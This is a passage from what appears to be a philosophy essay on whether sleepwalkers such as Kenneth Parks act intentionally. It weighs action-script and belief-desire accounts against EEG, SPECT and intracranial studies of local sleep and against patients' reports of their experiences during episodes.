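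Some representation of the destination probably lasted throughout the drive to the Woods's house and helped to select each turn. The word "ballistic" is therefore misleading, since a driver has to change course constantly, which a ball cannot do after it leaves your hand. Levy could point out that absent-minded drivers sometimes set off for the shop and find themselves on the way to work, because the surroundings seem to trigger the strongest habit, whatever the driver had in mind. But it would be a coincidence if the strongest habit at every junction led to the Woods's house.

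None of this shows that Parks intended to go to the house. A lasting goal is what we should expect if sleepwalkers pursue goals without intending them. But the lasting goal does weaken the comparison with utilization behavior, because a patient who puts on a second pair of glasses is responding to something in front of him, while Parks could not see his parents-in-law when he set out.

Some behavior is hard to explain by scripts, even combined with a lasting goal. Levy discusses a woman who took zolpidem, a sleeping drug, and then got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes. She invited friends to dinner and drinks the next day, and remembered nothing about it afterwards. Typing and pressing "send" are routines for anyone who does them every day, but choosing whom to invite, and for when, is less obviously a routine. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* gives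 a slightly different account, in which most of what sleepwalkers do is automatic and prompted by their surroundings, but they also make "primitive decisions" and begin new sequences of behavior. On that account, sleepwalkers rely on scripts but decide, to a small extent, how to combine them.

### Script goals and intentions

If Parks had a goal that lasted for the whole drive, Levy's definition of the information that matters for responsibility can help explain why that goal was not an intention. Levy counts information as available to a person if it is already influencing what they think or do and they could retrieve it easily, given a wide range of ordinary cues. The commuter intended to get to work even while she was thinking about her meeting, so a goal can be an intention when the person isn't thinking about it. She could have told a passenger where she was going if asked, and could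 have changed her mind if told that the office was closed. If Parks could have done neither, his goal really differed from her intention.

In a review of Levy's book, Timmerman and Clancy (2015) object that many attitudes the brain is not broadcasting are still available for broadcast, and that people would call them up and revise them if they cared enough. They think this may sometimes make an unconscious attitude the person's own. The objection counts against Levy's claims about people who are awake, but it supports his view of sleepwalkers, whose goals may not be available in this way. Timmerman and Clancy themselves think he makes a strong case that wholly unconscious people are not responsible for what they do.

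The test is principled but hard to apply. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* describes sleepwalkers as giving short and usually incomprehensible answers when someone speaks to them. That might be because they cannot call their goals to mind, or only because they cannot put them into words. It is also unclear whether an intention has to be available for reconsideration. A toddler climbing up to reach a biscuit can hardly weigh this aim against her long-term plans, yet she seems to intend to get the biscuit.

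Levy's comparisons suggest different conclusions about whether Parks acted intentionally. In *A will of one's own*, he and Bayne compared Parks's drive to utilization behavior. They said that utilization patients act for a reason they could normally acknowledge, such as that glasses are for wearing, even though it is a poor reason for putting on a second pair. Such behavior is close to intentional action. In his book, Levy compared the stabbing to the movements of an anarchic hand, which he and Bayne had argued should not count as the patient's actions at all. Both comparisons could be right if Parks's control over his behavior broke down further once he was inside the house. In that case, the claim that he pursued goals without intending them would not exactly describe either the drive or the stabbing.

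Levy and Bayne also say that people like Parks can use only some of their relevant beliefs, desires and intentions to guide what they do. This is true of everyone to some extent, as the case of Neil and the fifty-dollar bill shows, so the difference between a script's goal and a person's intention may be one of degree. A sleepwalker who goes to the toilet and back to bed may need hardly any beliefs beyond those built into the routine. The patient who looked for a fox in the wardrobe needed at least one more, because looking for a fox is not part of the learned routine of opening a wardrobe. The simplest explanation is that the patient believed there might be a fox inside and wanted to find it. On the standard theory, a belief and a desire of that kind make an action intentional.

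## The view that sleepwalkers act intentionally

Kenneth Parks drove his own car to a house he knew, and the patient searched a wardrobe for a fox. Someone who thought that both acted intentionally would need a different argument for each. If Parks acted on beliefs about the car and the route, those beliefs were true, and an onlooker who knew the family could have guessed where he was going. The patient's belief that a fox was there was false and seems to have come from a dream-like scene, so nobody watching could have guessed what the search was for.

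### Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci on Parks

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017), in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, argue that Parks's behavior should not be classed with reflexes and epileptic fits, because it had four features of ordinary action. It was directed at goals on several levels, since Parks opened the door to get to the car and started the car to get to the house. Driving the car took a great deal of coordination. His behavior also responded to his surroundings, since he must have dealt with other cars and at least four sets of traffic lights. Finally, it drew on his own skills and knowledge, since the trip, unlike the thrashing about that almost any sleeper can do, required someone who could drive and knew the way.

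Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci say that if Parks merely moved his body, we cannot explain any of this. That goes too far, because Levy's action scripts explain the coordination and much of the responsiveness, and a goal that lasted for the whole drive could explain the direction even if it was not an intention. The four features are good evidence that sleepwalking is not like a seizure, but we would also expect them if sleepwalkers pursue goals without intending anything.

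Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci argue that Parks's use of his individual skills and knowledge links the behavior to him. But a response can depend on someone's history without being their action. For example, your immune system reacts faster to a virus you have had before, but that reaction is not something you do. They also count getting into the house as a complex problem that Parks solved, although he had a key.

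Their other argument uses Davidson's test. They say that Parks knew the car he took was his, correctly believed that it was a good way to reach a house he knew was his parents-in-law's, and got there because he knew the way. If they are right, he passes the test easily, because "driving to his parents-in-law's house" is a true description of what he did, and he did it intentionally under that description.

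Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci also consider the possibility that Parks was confused about what he was doing. In an example of Davidson's, a man who means to fly to London, England, boards a plane to London, Ontario. He does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario, but he does board voluntarily. They suggest that something similar may be true of Parks. Even if he did not intend to do what he did, his mistake would not make his behavior a reflex.

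They conclude only that at least some of what Parks did was genuine action, and that it is "at least not obvious" that he behaved involuntarily. They do not claim that he intended to kill anyone. They are willing to accept Levy's suggestion that the violence began when something interrupted a script, but reply that an interruption at the house could not change what Parks had been doing on the road. They add that the stabbing was too skilled to be a reflex.

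They describe Parks's consciousness as clouded but not absent, because sleepwalkers have their eyes open and react to some of their surroundings. An anarchic hand also reacts to its surroundings, so this is weak evidence that he was conscious of anything. They agree with his acquittal and think ordinary blame would be inappropriate, though they argue that his victims could reasonably feel some resentment. One of their reasons for not blaming him is that he could not set complex goals or organize his behavior consistently around them. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier description of the drive as a complicated structure of goals. Perhaps they mean that he could carry out a complex goal but could not choose one after weighing it against others. If so, he had less of what makes ordinary action intentional than their first argument implies.

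### Acting on what a dream presents

The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Law prof doubts guilt of unaware killers* (2005) describes a lecture by Stephen Morse, an American law professor. He discussed a woman who killed her daughter with an axe while dreaming that she was in the Korean War. Suppose she dreamed that an enemy soldier was about to attack her, and mistook her daughter for him. If asked at that moment what she was doing, she might have said that she was fighting off a soldier, while anyone else in the room would have said that she was attacking her daughter.

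On the standard theory, the woman had a reason for what she did. She wanted to stay alive, she believed a soldier was about to kill her and that the axe would stop him, and this desire and these beliefs caused her to swing it. She did not want to hurt her daughter and did not believe her daughter was there. So she swung the axe intentionally but did not intentionally kill her daughter, just as you intentionally turn on the light without intentionally alerting the burglar.

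However, Davidson's test requires a *true* description, and there was no soldier. The woman would say she was fighting off a soldier, but that is not true of anything she did. "Striking the person in front of her" is true, and she did that intentionally because she took that person for a soldier. "Trying to defend herself" is also true, since people can try to do things that are impossible. Similarly, a sleeper who snatches a pillow from the bed because he dreams that it is a baby in a burning house would say that he was saving the baby. He saves nobody, but he intentionally picks up the thing on the bed, and he is trying to save a baby.

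The argument therefore works only if the dream connects with what the sleeper's body is doing. If the woman had dreamed that she was firing a rifle from a trench while her arms swung an axe, nothing in the dream would have given her a reason to swing an axe. At most she would have been trying to shoot someone, and the swing would have been an accident caused by her condition. Sleep research would have to establish how often sleepwalkers' dreams match their movements. The same question comes up again with RBD, in which people often seem to act out their dreams.

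In an earlier paper, *Culpability and control*, Morse (1994) discusses a similar case in which the person is awake. The person is sitting on a table with their legs dangling, and Morse lists nine ways in which one of the legs might rise. In two of them the person does nothing, because someone taps the knee and sets off a reflex, or someone much stronger lifts the leg. Morse thinks the person acts intentionally in the other seven. In one of these, somebody has slipped a drug into the person's drink, and the person kicks at a rabid dog that is not there. In another, a hypnotist has told the person to raise the leg at a snap of the fingers. Morse allows that such people may deserve an excuse, but it would be an excuse for something they did.

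The woman with the axe resembles the person who kicks at the dog, since both defend themselves against something unreal. But the person kicking at the dog is awake and has many true beliefs alongside the false one. They know that they are sitting on a table and that rabid dogs are dangerous, and they might become suspicious if the dog made no sound. The dreaming woman may have had few true beliefs available to her. That alone does not clearly make her action unintentional, because a person can act intentionally while being wrong about nearly everything. But a state so cut off from the rest of what someone knows might not be a belief at all.

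It seems more natural to say that the sleeping woman believed in the soldier for as long as her dream lasted than that she only imagined him. Perhaps people do only imagine their dreams, much as a cinema audience imagines what happens in a film. Someone who ducks when a spear flies toward the camera does not believe in the spear and does not duck intentionally. If the woman was like that, her dream would have set off her movements without giving her a reason for them. But the person in the cinema knows all along that it is only a film, while the dreaming woman had no such knowledge to hold her back. Using an axe also takes more steps than ducking.

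None of this helps much with Parks, because there is no evidence that he was dreaming about an attacker or anything else. The case that he acted intentionally depends on his having acted on true beliefs about the car, the road and the house.

### Williams and Moore on what the law needs

Bernard Williams thinks that people can do things on purpose in their sleep. In *Voluntary acts and responsible agents*, Williams (1995) counts something as an action only if it shows some degree of control, which excludes the knee-jerk reflex but, he thinks, not everything a sleeper does. He thinks the language of purposive action fits Lady Macbeth "beyond dispute" when she walks in her sleep with her eyes open (though "their sense is shut," as an onlooker remarks) and rubs her hands for a quarter of an hour at a time, as if to wash them.

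Williams is probably right about the language. Audiences easily understand that Lady Macbeth is trying to wash her hands, even though she has no water and her hands are clean. But Shakespeare wrote her that way, so the scene shows how readily we describe a sleepwalker as having a purpose, not whether real sleepwalkers have one. Michael Moore, who denies that unconscious sleepwalkers act, could accept everything Williams says about the scene and reply that ordinary language is misleading here.

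Their direct exchange, in a 1994 symposium on Moore's book, was about a more general issue. Williams named his contribution after Dr. Caligari, the hypnotist in a silent film who sends a sleepwalker out to commit murders. He argued that the law sometimes requires answers that ordinary speakers don't need to give. If one man poisons another in March and the victim dies in June, most people would describe those events without saying when the killing happened, but a court may have to choose a date. It may also have to choose a place if a bullet crosses a border before hitting the victim.

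Williams thought the philosophy of action should explain why such questions are hard but could not be expected to answer them. He compared them to the question of when exactly a man becomes bald. He added that a court can still have a good reason to draw a line, but that the reason has to come from the purposes of the law. Those purposes vary, which is why the law usually requires a different kind of intention for a crime than for a civil wrong.

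If this applies to sleepwalking, a court can decide whether Parks's drive was a voluntary act without a philosophical account of what action is. It can draw the line according to the purpose of the voluntary act requirement. Its decision might then be legally correct without showing whether Parks acted.

Moore replied that when the law requires a voluntary act, it requires a real action, which he regards as a natural kind of event that metaphysicians can investigate. He held this because he thought that punishment should follow desert, and that desert depends on whether the person acted. He traced Williams's doubts to two deeper disagreements. Williams believed that punishment has purposes besides giving people what they deserve, and he did not believe that desert is a fact independent of human minds and conventions. Moore did not try to settle either disagreement.

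Moore does not think metaphysics answers every legal question about action. The rule against double jeopardy forbids the state from punishing someone twice for the same offense, so courts need a way to count offenses. Moore thinks they should count the wrongs a person did, not the separate acts, because it is the number of wrongs that affects what the person deserves. He and Williams therefore agree that a legal rule's purpose determines whether the metaphysics of action is relevant to it, but they disagree about how often it is relevant.

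Moore's reply gives someone who shares his view of punishment a reason to want to know whether sleepwalking is an action, but it doesn't show that the question has a definite answer. If desert depends on action, and there are borderline cases of action, as there are of baldness, then there will be borderline cases of desert too.

What Parks deserved also probably does not depend on whether he acted. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci think he did, and Moore thinks unconscious sleepwalkers do not act, but neither view implies that Parks deserved punishment. The distinction matters more for minor offenses. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci point out that automatism is a defense even where the prosecution does not have to prove intention. For example, a sleepwalker might drive through a red light in a place where this is an offense whatever the driver intended. If he was not acting, he has a complete defense,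 but if he was acting in a clouded state, he may have to pay a fine. Yet he does not seem to deserve the fine in either case.

Morse took a position between the two. He thought that the metaphysics of action was still a mystery and would probably remain one for some time. But he thought that criminal lawyers could not avoid the subject, because the law explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. If so, a court most needs to know whether any beliefs and desires were behind a sleepwalker's behavior.

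### Whether the beliefs and desires are really there

We can easily describe almost any organized movement in terms of beliefs and desires. An aircraft's autopilot holds a course, coordinates several controls and corrects for the wind. A passenger might say that it wants to get to Lisbon and believes the plane has drifted north, but nobody concludes that the autopilot has reasons of its own. A skeptic can say that Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci have done the same thing with Parks by describing his well-organized drive as if he had been awake.

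Part of Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci's argument is open to this charge. They say there is no reason to assume that Parks lacked a desire to open the door or drive the car, or that his beliefs did not cause him to do so. But this does not show that he had such a desire or that his beliefs caused his actions. Levy had also offered a reason to doubt the role of Parks's beliefs, at least for the stabbing, which he attributed to low-level motor representations instead. They quote Levy's remark in a footnote but do not answer it.

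They are right that Parks knew the way to the house, but he also knew it while he was lying motionless on the couch. To show that he acted on this knowledge, they would have to show that it guided him as a belief does, by combining with other things he knew and wanted. Suppose the car had not started. A man who wanted to be at the house and believed the car would get him there might have called a taxi or given up, while a man who was only following a routine might have kept turning the key. As far as anyone knows, the car started normally, so the drive fits both explanations.

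The tire iron is harder to explain as part of a routine. Parks may have had a reason for carrying it, such as a belief that he was in danger, but nobody knows what he believed. The skeptic objects to inventing a belief to explain why he carried it.

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci also make a concession that weakens their use of Davidson. They call the causal connections between Parks's beliefs and desires and what he did in his sleep "clearly anomalous," but say that this is not the point. It may not matter to their argument about responsibility, which is meant to show that Parks was neither deranged nor a different person that night. But on the standard theory, a belief and a desire make an action intentional only if they cause it in the right way. If a waiter wants to drop a tray on a rude customer, and the thought shakes him so much that the tray slips, he has not dropped it intentionally.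 To pass Davidson's test, Parks's drive must have been caused by his beliefs and desires in a more normal way than that, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci do not explain what was normal about it.

Defenders of this view can partly answer the skeptic, whose objection may apply to waking people too. Ordinary drivers also rely on scripts, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci stress that the same mechanisms may be at work in both conditions. If following a script is compatible with belief and desire in a commuter, it could be in a sleepwalker too. But we have more evidence of a commuter's beliefs than the drive itself, which is all we have for Parks, because she can say where she is going and will take another road if hers is closed.

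The skeptic will find it harder to explain why a patient opened a wardrobe to look for a fox, since the search is explained by a belief about a fox rather than a learned routine. The case for intention is therefore stronger for this patient than for a man who drove 23 km, although the drive was far more complicated.

The case still rests on the patient's own account. Someone who wakes up in front of an open wardrobe may want an explanation and invent one without realizing it. The evidence would be stronger if the patient had asked where the fox was while still searching, because a remark made then could not be an attempt to explain the episode afterwards.

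## Which parts of the brain are awake during sleepwalking

The three views imply different things about which mental systems keep working during an episode. Levy thinks much of what Kenneth Parks knew could not affect what he did, while Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci think his beliefs still guided him. Nobody recorded Parks's brain that night, but researchers who recorded other people's brains during milder episodes found that some parts can be awake while others are asleep.

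### Local sleep and how researchers detect it

In local sleep, some regions of the brain show sleep-like activity while others show wake-like activity. Scarpelli, Alfonsi and Gorgoni (2022) explain in *Parasomnias and Disruptive Sleep-Related Disorders* that this mixture can occur during sleep, wakefulness and the transitions between them.

Researchers mostly tell whether a brain region is asleep by measuring two kinds of electrical activity. Slow waves arise when many neurons repeatedly fall silent together for a fraction of a second and then fire together, which probably makes it hard for the region to do much sustained work. Faster activity, at roughly 18 to 30 waves per second, is more typical of waking. A region counts as asleep if its slow waves are strong, and as awake if they are weak and its fast activity is strong. This classification doesn't work when both are strong, as often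 happens during parasomnia episodes.

Electrodes on the scalp record both kinds of activity from moment to moment, but they mix signals from different regions. High-density EEG reduces this problem by using 256 electrodes and a computer model of the head to estimate where in the brain the signals came from. Surgeons sometimes put electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. These electrodes are far more precise, but they cover only the places where the surgeons suspected a problem. SPECT (single-photon emission computed tomography) measures blood flow. Doctors inject a slightly radioactive tracer, which lodges in the brain where blood flow is high, and scan the person afterwards. The scan covers the whole brain, but it cannot show how activity changed from second to second.

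### One scan and a few recordings from inside the brain

SPECT suits the study of sleepwalking because the patient does not have to be in the scanner during the episode. In *SPECT during sleepwalking*, Bassetti and colleagues (2000) studied a 16-year-old who sleepwalked once or twice a night, injecting the tracer 24 seconds after an episode began. Blood flow was more than 25 percent higher than in deep sleep in the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain toward the back, and in the front of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. A first-person account of the scan in Scientific American's *Are Sleepwalking Killers Conscious?* adds that regions involved in attention, insight, planning and judgment were less active than in healthy people who were awake.

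The second result compares the planning regions with those of waking people, so it does not show that they were fully asleep. They could still have been more active than in deep sleep. The scan also captured one episode in one person.

The first recording from inside the brain came nine years later, in *Evidence of dissociated arousal states during NREM parasomnia* (Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues, 2009). The patient was a 20-year-old man whose epilepsy had not responded to treatment. During the recording he had a confusional arousal, in which he sat up and spoke briefly. His motor cortex, which controls movement, and his cingulate cortex were aroused, while slow waves became stronger in the frontal and parietal association areas, which combine information from other parts of the brain. This pattern appeared before he moved and lasted throughout the episode.

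A later paper, *Dissociated local arousal states underlying essential clinical features* (Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues, 2012), again found the frontal association cortex asleep in a patient with confusional arousals. The hippocampus was also asleep, while the motor and cingulate cortex and the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, were awake. People need the hippocampus to form new memories of events, so this patient might have forgotten an episode whether or not they experienced anything during it.

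*Confusional arousals during non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2018) reports a larger set of recordings, from 19 episodes in five people with epilepsy. The electrodes were in 30 areas of cortex that were neither damaged nor a source of seizures. Slow waves increased in the frontal regions just before the episodes, as expected from Terzaghi's work. But slow and fast activity also occurred together in the same regions, so a region could not always be classed as either asleep or awake. *Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep*, a review of disorders of arousal in adults, adds that the pattern in such recordings varies between patients and within the same patient.

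### High-density EEG

Researchers can use high-density EEG on people without epilepsy. *Scalp and Source Power Topography in Sleepwalking and Sleep Terrors* (2016) compared 15 adults who had disorders of arousal with 15 good sleepers of the same sex and similar age, on nights when nobody had an episode. The patients had weaker slow waves over the central and parietal parts of the scalp, relative to the rest of the brain. Using a head model to estimate the source, the study located the difference in the cingulate cortex and in areas involved in movement. The same difference appeared in REM sleep and while the patients were awake. It may be a lasting trait that makes these regions likely to wake before others, but these recordings do not show what happens during an episode.

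*High-density EEG power topography and connectivity during confusional arousal* (Castelnovo, Amacker and colleagues, 2022) reports two nights of recordings from a 12-year-old boy who had sleepwalked since he was four. The researchers compared 20 confusional arousals, each 15 to 30 seconds long, with the deep sleep a few minutes before. In the first six seconds after he moved, slow waves were stronger than before almost everywhere except in the upper parietal cortex and the precuneus, an area on the brain's inner surface involved in remembering events and thinking about oneself. After another six seconds the increase had faded, and slow waves in these two areas fell below their level in deep sleep. Castelnovo and colleagues think consciousness may partly return during episodes, although probably in an altered form.

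They also found more connections between distant regions than in deep sleep. This could matter for the accounts of Levy and Bayne, since both depend on whether the parts of a sleepwalker's mind can share information. However, the study's measure of connection shows only that activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, not that the boy could have used anything the regions exchanged. Castelnovo and colleagues also say that researchers have too little comparable data from ordinary sleep and waking to interpret the result properly.

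Two studies published in 2026 are much larger. In *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026) recorded 79 episodes in 20 patients over two sessions, the second after 25 hours without sleep. When patients reached deep sleep in the second session, the researchers played increasingly loud tones. The tones set off 34 episodes, noises in the building set off six, and 39 began spontaneously. During the episodes, slow waves were weaker than in ordinary sleep over the center and back of the head, but not significantly different at the front. Fast activity at the front was stronger than in sleep, and even stronger than when the patients were awake. Some of this activity may have come from muscles in the face and scalp, which produce fast signals that are hard to remove from a recording. Valomon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and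 also that going without sleep may have altered the patients' brain activity.

The other study asked how an episode differs from an ordinary arousal, such as when a sleeper turns over or scratches without opening their eyes. In *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias*, Amacker, Veneruso and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 children and 22 adults, and could analyze 17 of the children and 20 of the adults. Three sleep specialists watched videos of 311 movements that began in deep sleep. They could not agree on how to classify about a quarter of the movements, and classified the rest as 84 parasomnia episodes and 146 ordinary arousals.

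Slow waves became stronger over much of the brain in the five seconds before an episode. Once the patients moved, slow waves in the frontal lobes stayed stronger than they had been in deep sleep a few minutes earlier. Those in the motor and parietal areas became weaker than in deep sleep, usually within five to ten seconds. Amacker and colleagues note that the parietal change resembles the one reported in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* for episodes in which patients had experiences. The frontal slow waves were also stronger than in ordinary arousals, in both children and adults. Amacker and colleagues conclude that an episode begins like any other arousal, but the arousal fails to spread properly to the front of the brain.

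### Whether the frontal cortex is asleep

Most of these studies found that motor areas are awake, or close to it, during an episode, but their findings on other regions are less consistent. Terzaghi and colleagues found strong slow waves in the parietal association cortex, while the high-density studies found weak ones in much of the parietal lobe. Electrodes inside the brain sample only a few spots, so both results could be right. Findings on the cingulate cortex also conflict. Amacker and colleagues found that slow waves weakened at the back, which fits Bassetti's scan, but strengthened at the front. Yet Biresaw, Vitrai and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies in *Brain localization and morphological changes in NREM parasomnias* and concluded that the front part was the region that woke up most consistently. They also called the findings on brain activity before and during episodes "not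 consistent, sometimes contradictory."

The disagreement about the frontal lobes matters most for philosophers, because people rely on these regions to plan, weigh outcomes and stop themselves. Amacker and colleagues found stronger frontal slow waves during episodes than during ordinary sleep, while Valomon and colleagues found no significant difference. In 2022, Cataldi and colleagues studied 20 adults and found weaker slow waves during episodes, especially at the very front of the brain.

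Amacker and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain their disagreement with Cataldi. They used only nights that followed normal sleep, removed interference from the recordings more cautiously, and estimated activity in the brain itself instead of at the scalp. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them by analyzing the same recordings both ways. Eye movements may also have contributed to the frontal slow waves, since they produce slow signals at the front of the head, and patients had their eyes open in most of the parasomnia episodes and closed in the ordinary arousals. But eye movements are probably not the whole explanation, because Amacker and colleagues used software to remove such signals, and recordings from inside the brain, where eye movements are much less of a problem, also contain strong frontal slow waves.

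The results may conflict less than they seem to. Frontal slow waves could weaken during an episode, as Cataldi and colleagues found, and still be much stronger than in a person who is awake. Valomon and colleagues found that slow waves across the whole scalp were weaker than in sleep but stronger than in waking. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the frontal lobes are not fully awake in most recorded episodes. The evidence does not establish that they are asleep, particularly since most studies that measured fast activity there found that it increased.

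A mixture of sleep and waking also occurs outside parasomnias. *Intracerebral Dynamics of Sleep Arousals* reports recordings from inside the brains of 26 patients during ordinary arousals. Their brains did not wake up uniformly, and in one type of arousal slow waves became stronger across all the lobes. Sleepwalkers may differ from other people in where the slow waves persist and for how long.

### From half a minute in bed to a long drive

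Hardly any of these recordings are of sleepwalking in the usual sense. Only one of the 84 episodes in the study by Amacker and colleagues included an attempt to walk. The boy whom Castelnovo and colleagues recorded wandered around his house two or three times a week, but not in the laboratory. Valomon and colleagues recorded confusional arousals and a lot of sleep-talking. The review *Sleepwalking and other ambulatory behaviours during sleep* (2005) recommends that patients' families film episodes at home because complex episodes are difficult to capture in a laboratory. Home videos, however, don't record brain activity.

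Short episodes may tell us about long ones because both seem to start in the same way. *EEG Activation Does Not Differ in Simple and Complex Episodes* (2022) examined the seconds before patients moved and did not find a difference in EEG activation between simple and complex behavior. But episodes that start alike may still differ later. In the boy's episodes, the distribution of slow waves changed noticeably within 18 seconds. Amacker and colleagues analyzed 15 seconds after the first movement, while Parks's drive usually took at least ten minutes, or forty times as long.

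Nobody knows whether the frontal lobes stay as they were at the start of a ten-minute episode, slowly wake up, or alternate between their initial state and wakefulness. Valomon and colleagues found weaker slow waves in more complex episodes, but they had too few episodes to rule out chance. If the trend is real and extends to behavior more complex than what patients do in bed, a sleepwalker who drives across a city may be considerably more awake than one who sits up and stares. Then it would be a mistake to infer from recordings of patients in bed that Parks's frontal cortex was asleep on the highway.

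### Why a sleeping frontal cortex does not settle whether someone intended anything

Suppose that Parks's frontal cortex had in fact been full of slow waves all the way to the house. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Parks's frontal cortex was asleep during the drive.
2. Nobody can intend anything while their frontal cortex is asleep.
3. Therefore, Parks did not intend to drive to the house.

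Whether intending requires an awake frontal cortex depends partly on what an intention is, so a recording could not settle that question, even if it established what state his frontal cortex was in.

If a person must be able to reconsider an intention and check it against their other aims, then a sleeping frontal cortex would be good evidence that Parks had no intention. The frontal areas where Amacker and colleagues found persistent slow waves help awake people remember their plans, combine goals and judge how much an outcome matters. If these areas were not working, Parks might well have been unable to notice that he had no reason to be on the road at that hour. This would fit both Schopp's explanation and Levy's.

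The standard causal theory, however, does not require people to be able to review a belief or desire while they act on it. In the case of the woman who killed her daughter with an axe while dreaming about the Korean War, a sleeping frontal cortex could explain why she never wondered what an enemy soldier was doing in her home. It would not show that she didn't believe he was there. We would therefore expect a recording to show strong frontal slow waves if she acted intentionally on a false belief that she was unable to question.

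Evidence from waking life also makes it hard to defend the rule that intention requires a fully active frontal cortex. Hrozanova and colleagues describe a SPECT study of sleepwalkers after a night without sleep. In deep sleep, the sleepwalkers had less blood flow in parts of their frontal and parietal lobes than other people did. Hrozanova and colleagues suggest that this may cause the impaired awareness and poor judgment typical of episodes. But the sleepwalkers also had less blood flow in frontal and parietal regions while resting awake, and sleepwalkers can clearly form intentions during the day. A much larger reduction might still make intention impossible. To show this, researchers would need an independent way to tell whether someone intends something, and would then have to find out how much frontal activity intending requires.

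It is just as risky to infer that sleepwalkers are acting intentionally because their motor areas are awake. These areas are also active in some epileptic seizures. In the study by Amacker and colleagues, slow waves in the motor areas were, if anything, weaker during ordinary arousals than during parasomnia episodes. So if weak slow waves there were enough to show intentional action, scratching or rolling over in deep sleep would count at least as clearly as sitting up and looking around during an episode, yet few people would call rolling over in deep sleep intentional.

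Valomon and colleagues propose a more specific test: tracking activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region toward the front of the brain's movement system that helps to start movements, and measuring how it influences the motor cortex. They think this could clarify the role of volition in parasomnias, which might combine strong volition with little consciousness. Bayne, who argues that volitions must be conscious, would deny that this combination is possible. He could accept any result from the region and say it showed a brain process that normally accompanies willing. Someone who thinks volitions can be unconscious could describe the same result as the sleepwalker's own volition.

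Moore could also cite the recordings, which seem to show part of the brain producing movement while the person sleeps, but this assumes that a process belongs to the person only when the frontal cortex is awake. It would be more informative to know what people can do while their frontal slow waves are strong, such as whether they can answer a question or change direction when someone calls to them. In the study by Amacker and colleagues, technicians called the patient's name and asked questions such as "Where are we?" only if an episode had lasted more than 20 to 30 seconds, which was after the 15 seconds that the researchers analyzed.

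## What sleepwalkers experience and remember

Researchers can only learn what a sleepwalking episode is like for the sleepwalker by asking afterward. In the 1960s, most researchers thought sleepwalkers were largely unconscious and therefore experienced nothing. If they were right, Bayne's argument would count against volition in every episode, and the patient who described looking for a fox in a wardrobe must have made up that explanation on waking.

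### How the automatism view lost ground

Researchers discovered REM sleep in 1953 and soon thought of it as the dreaming state. When they first recorded the brain activity of sleepwalkers, in the 1960s, they found that episodes began in deep NREM sleep, which they thought was largely dreamless. In 1965 Gastaut and Broughton called sleepwalking an "ambulatory automatism." Roger Broughton, who later testified for Kenneth Parks, argued in *Sleep disorders* (1968) that sleepwalking, sleep terrors and bedwetting occur as a sleeper rouses from deep sleep, and almost never in REM sleep. Doctors still accept this account of when sleepwalking starts.

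Broughton was more cautious about what sleepwalkers experience. He wrote that nobody had been able to demonstrate dreaming or other mental activity just before an attack, "or even a psychological void," so he did not claim to have shown that sleepwalkers experience nothing. The evidence that they experience nothing came largely from two 1966 studies, in which children who had episodes in the laboratory remembered nothing of them, whether they woke straight afterwards or in the morning. Castelnovo, Siclari and colleagues (2024), in *Conscious experiences during non-rapid eye movement sleep parasomnias*, counted four children in one study and seven in the other.

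Later research made it hard to infer that someone in deep sleep is unconscious. Healthy people woken from NREM sleep sometimes reported dreams, even from the deepest stage. In 1974 Fisher and colleagues studied 275 sleep terrors in 12 people, who recalled an experience immediately after 58 percent of the episodes.

The diagnostic manuals still reflect the older view, listing partial or complete amnesia, and little or no dream imagery, among the criteria for a disorder of arousal. Castelnovo and colleagues have seen doctors withhold the diagnosis because a patient described vivid experiences. This can distort the evidence, because a clinic that follows the criteria strictly will exclude the patients who remember most, and those who remain will seem to confirm that sleepwalkers forget.

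### What patients recall over a lifetime

Most studies since then have asked patients what they remember from any episode they have ever had. In 2009 Oudiette and colleagues interviewed 38 adults, of whom 71 percent recalled at least one dream-like experience, nearly always a single visual scene. The review by Castelnovo and colleagues gives a similar figure, 77 percent, for the 45 patients Baldini's team interviewed. Siclari (2024) interviewed 35 adults in depth for *Consciousness in non-REM-parasomnia episodes*, and 94 percent recalled an experience from at least one episode.

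In these percentages, someone who remembers one of 300 episodes counts the same as someone who remembers them all. In Siclari's study, only about a third of the patients said they remembered their experiences often or always. Her patients also had at least one episode a week, so they had many chances to remember something.

Siclari's patients described a dream scene in which they felt awake. Some perceived the room correctly but were convinced that something in it was dangerous. Others mistook one person for another or saw things that were not there, and in rare cases a patient hallucinated the entire setting. About three quarters said that their insight was often impaired, which fits the frontal slow waves that Amacker and colleagues recorded in other patients. But 36 percent said that they frequently or always had episodes in which they behaved automatically, with little or no consciousness.

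Children remember less of their episodes than adults do. In *Mental Activity During Episodes of Sleepwalking, Night Terrors or Confusional Arousals* (2021), most of the 25 adults recalled at least one experience, while 14 of the 20 children recalled none. One child who did remember had experienced the bedroom as a soccer field and seen the ball fly out of the window. Children may have fewer experiences to report, since young children also recall fewer ordinary dreams than adults do. They are less likely to wake up soon after an episode, so they have less chance to notice an experience before it fades. In either case, the children studied in 1966 were a poor basis for conclusions about adults.

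Many published cases describe vivid experiences, but they are little help in estimating how common such experiences are. One man remembered throwing a butter dish out of the window at age ten because he believed it was a bomb. A woman with sleep-related eating disorder dreamed of finding a safe place for some lettuce. Longe, Omodan and colleagues (2022), in *Non-REM parasomnias*, reviewed 16 studies, ten of them case reports, covering 195 adults. They included only studies that described dream content, and left out one in which the patient recalled nothing. Only three of the 16 studies collected reports right after an episode during an overnight recording. In the other 13, patients had time to forget or add details.

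### Interviews straight after an episode

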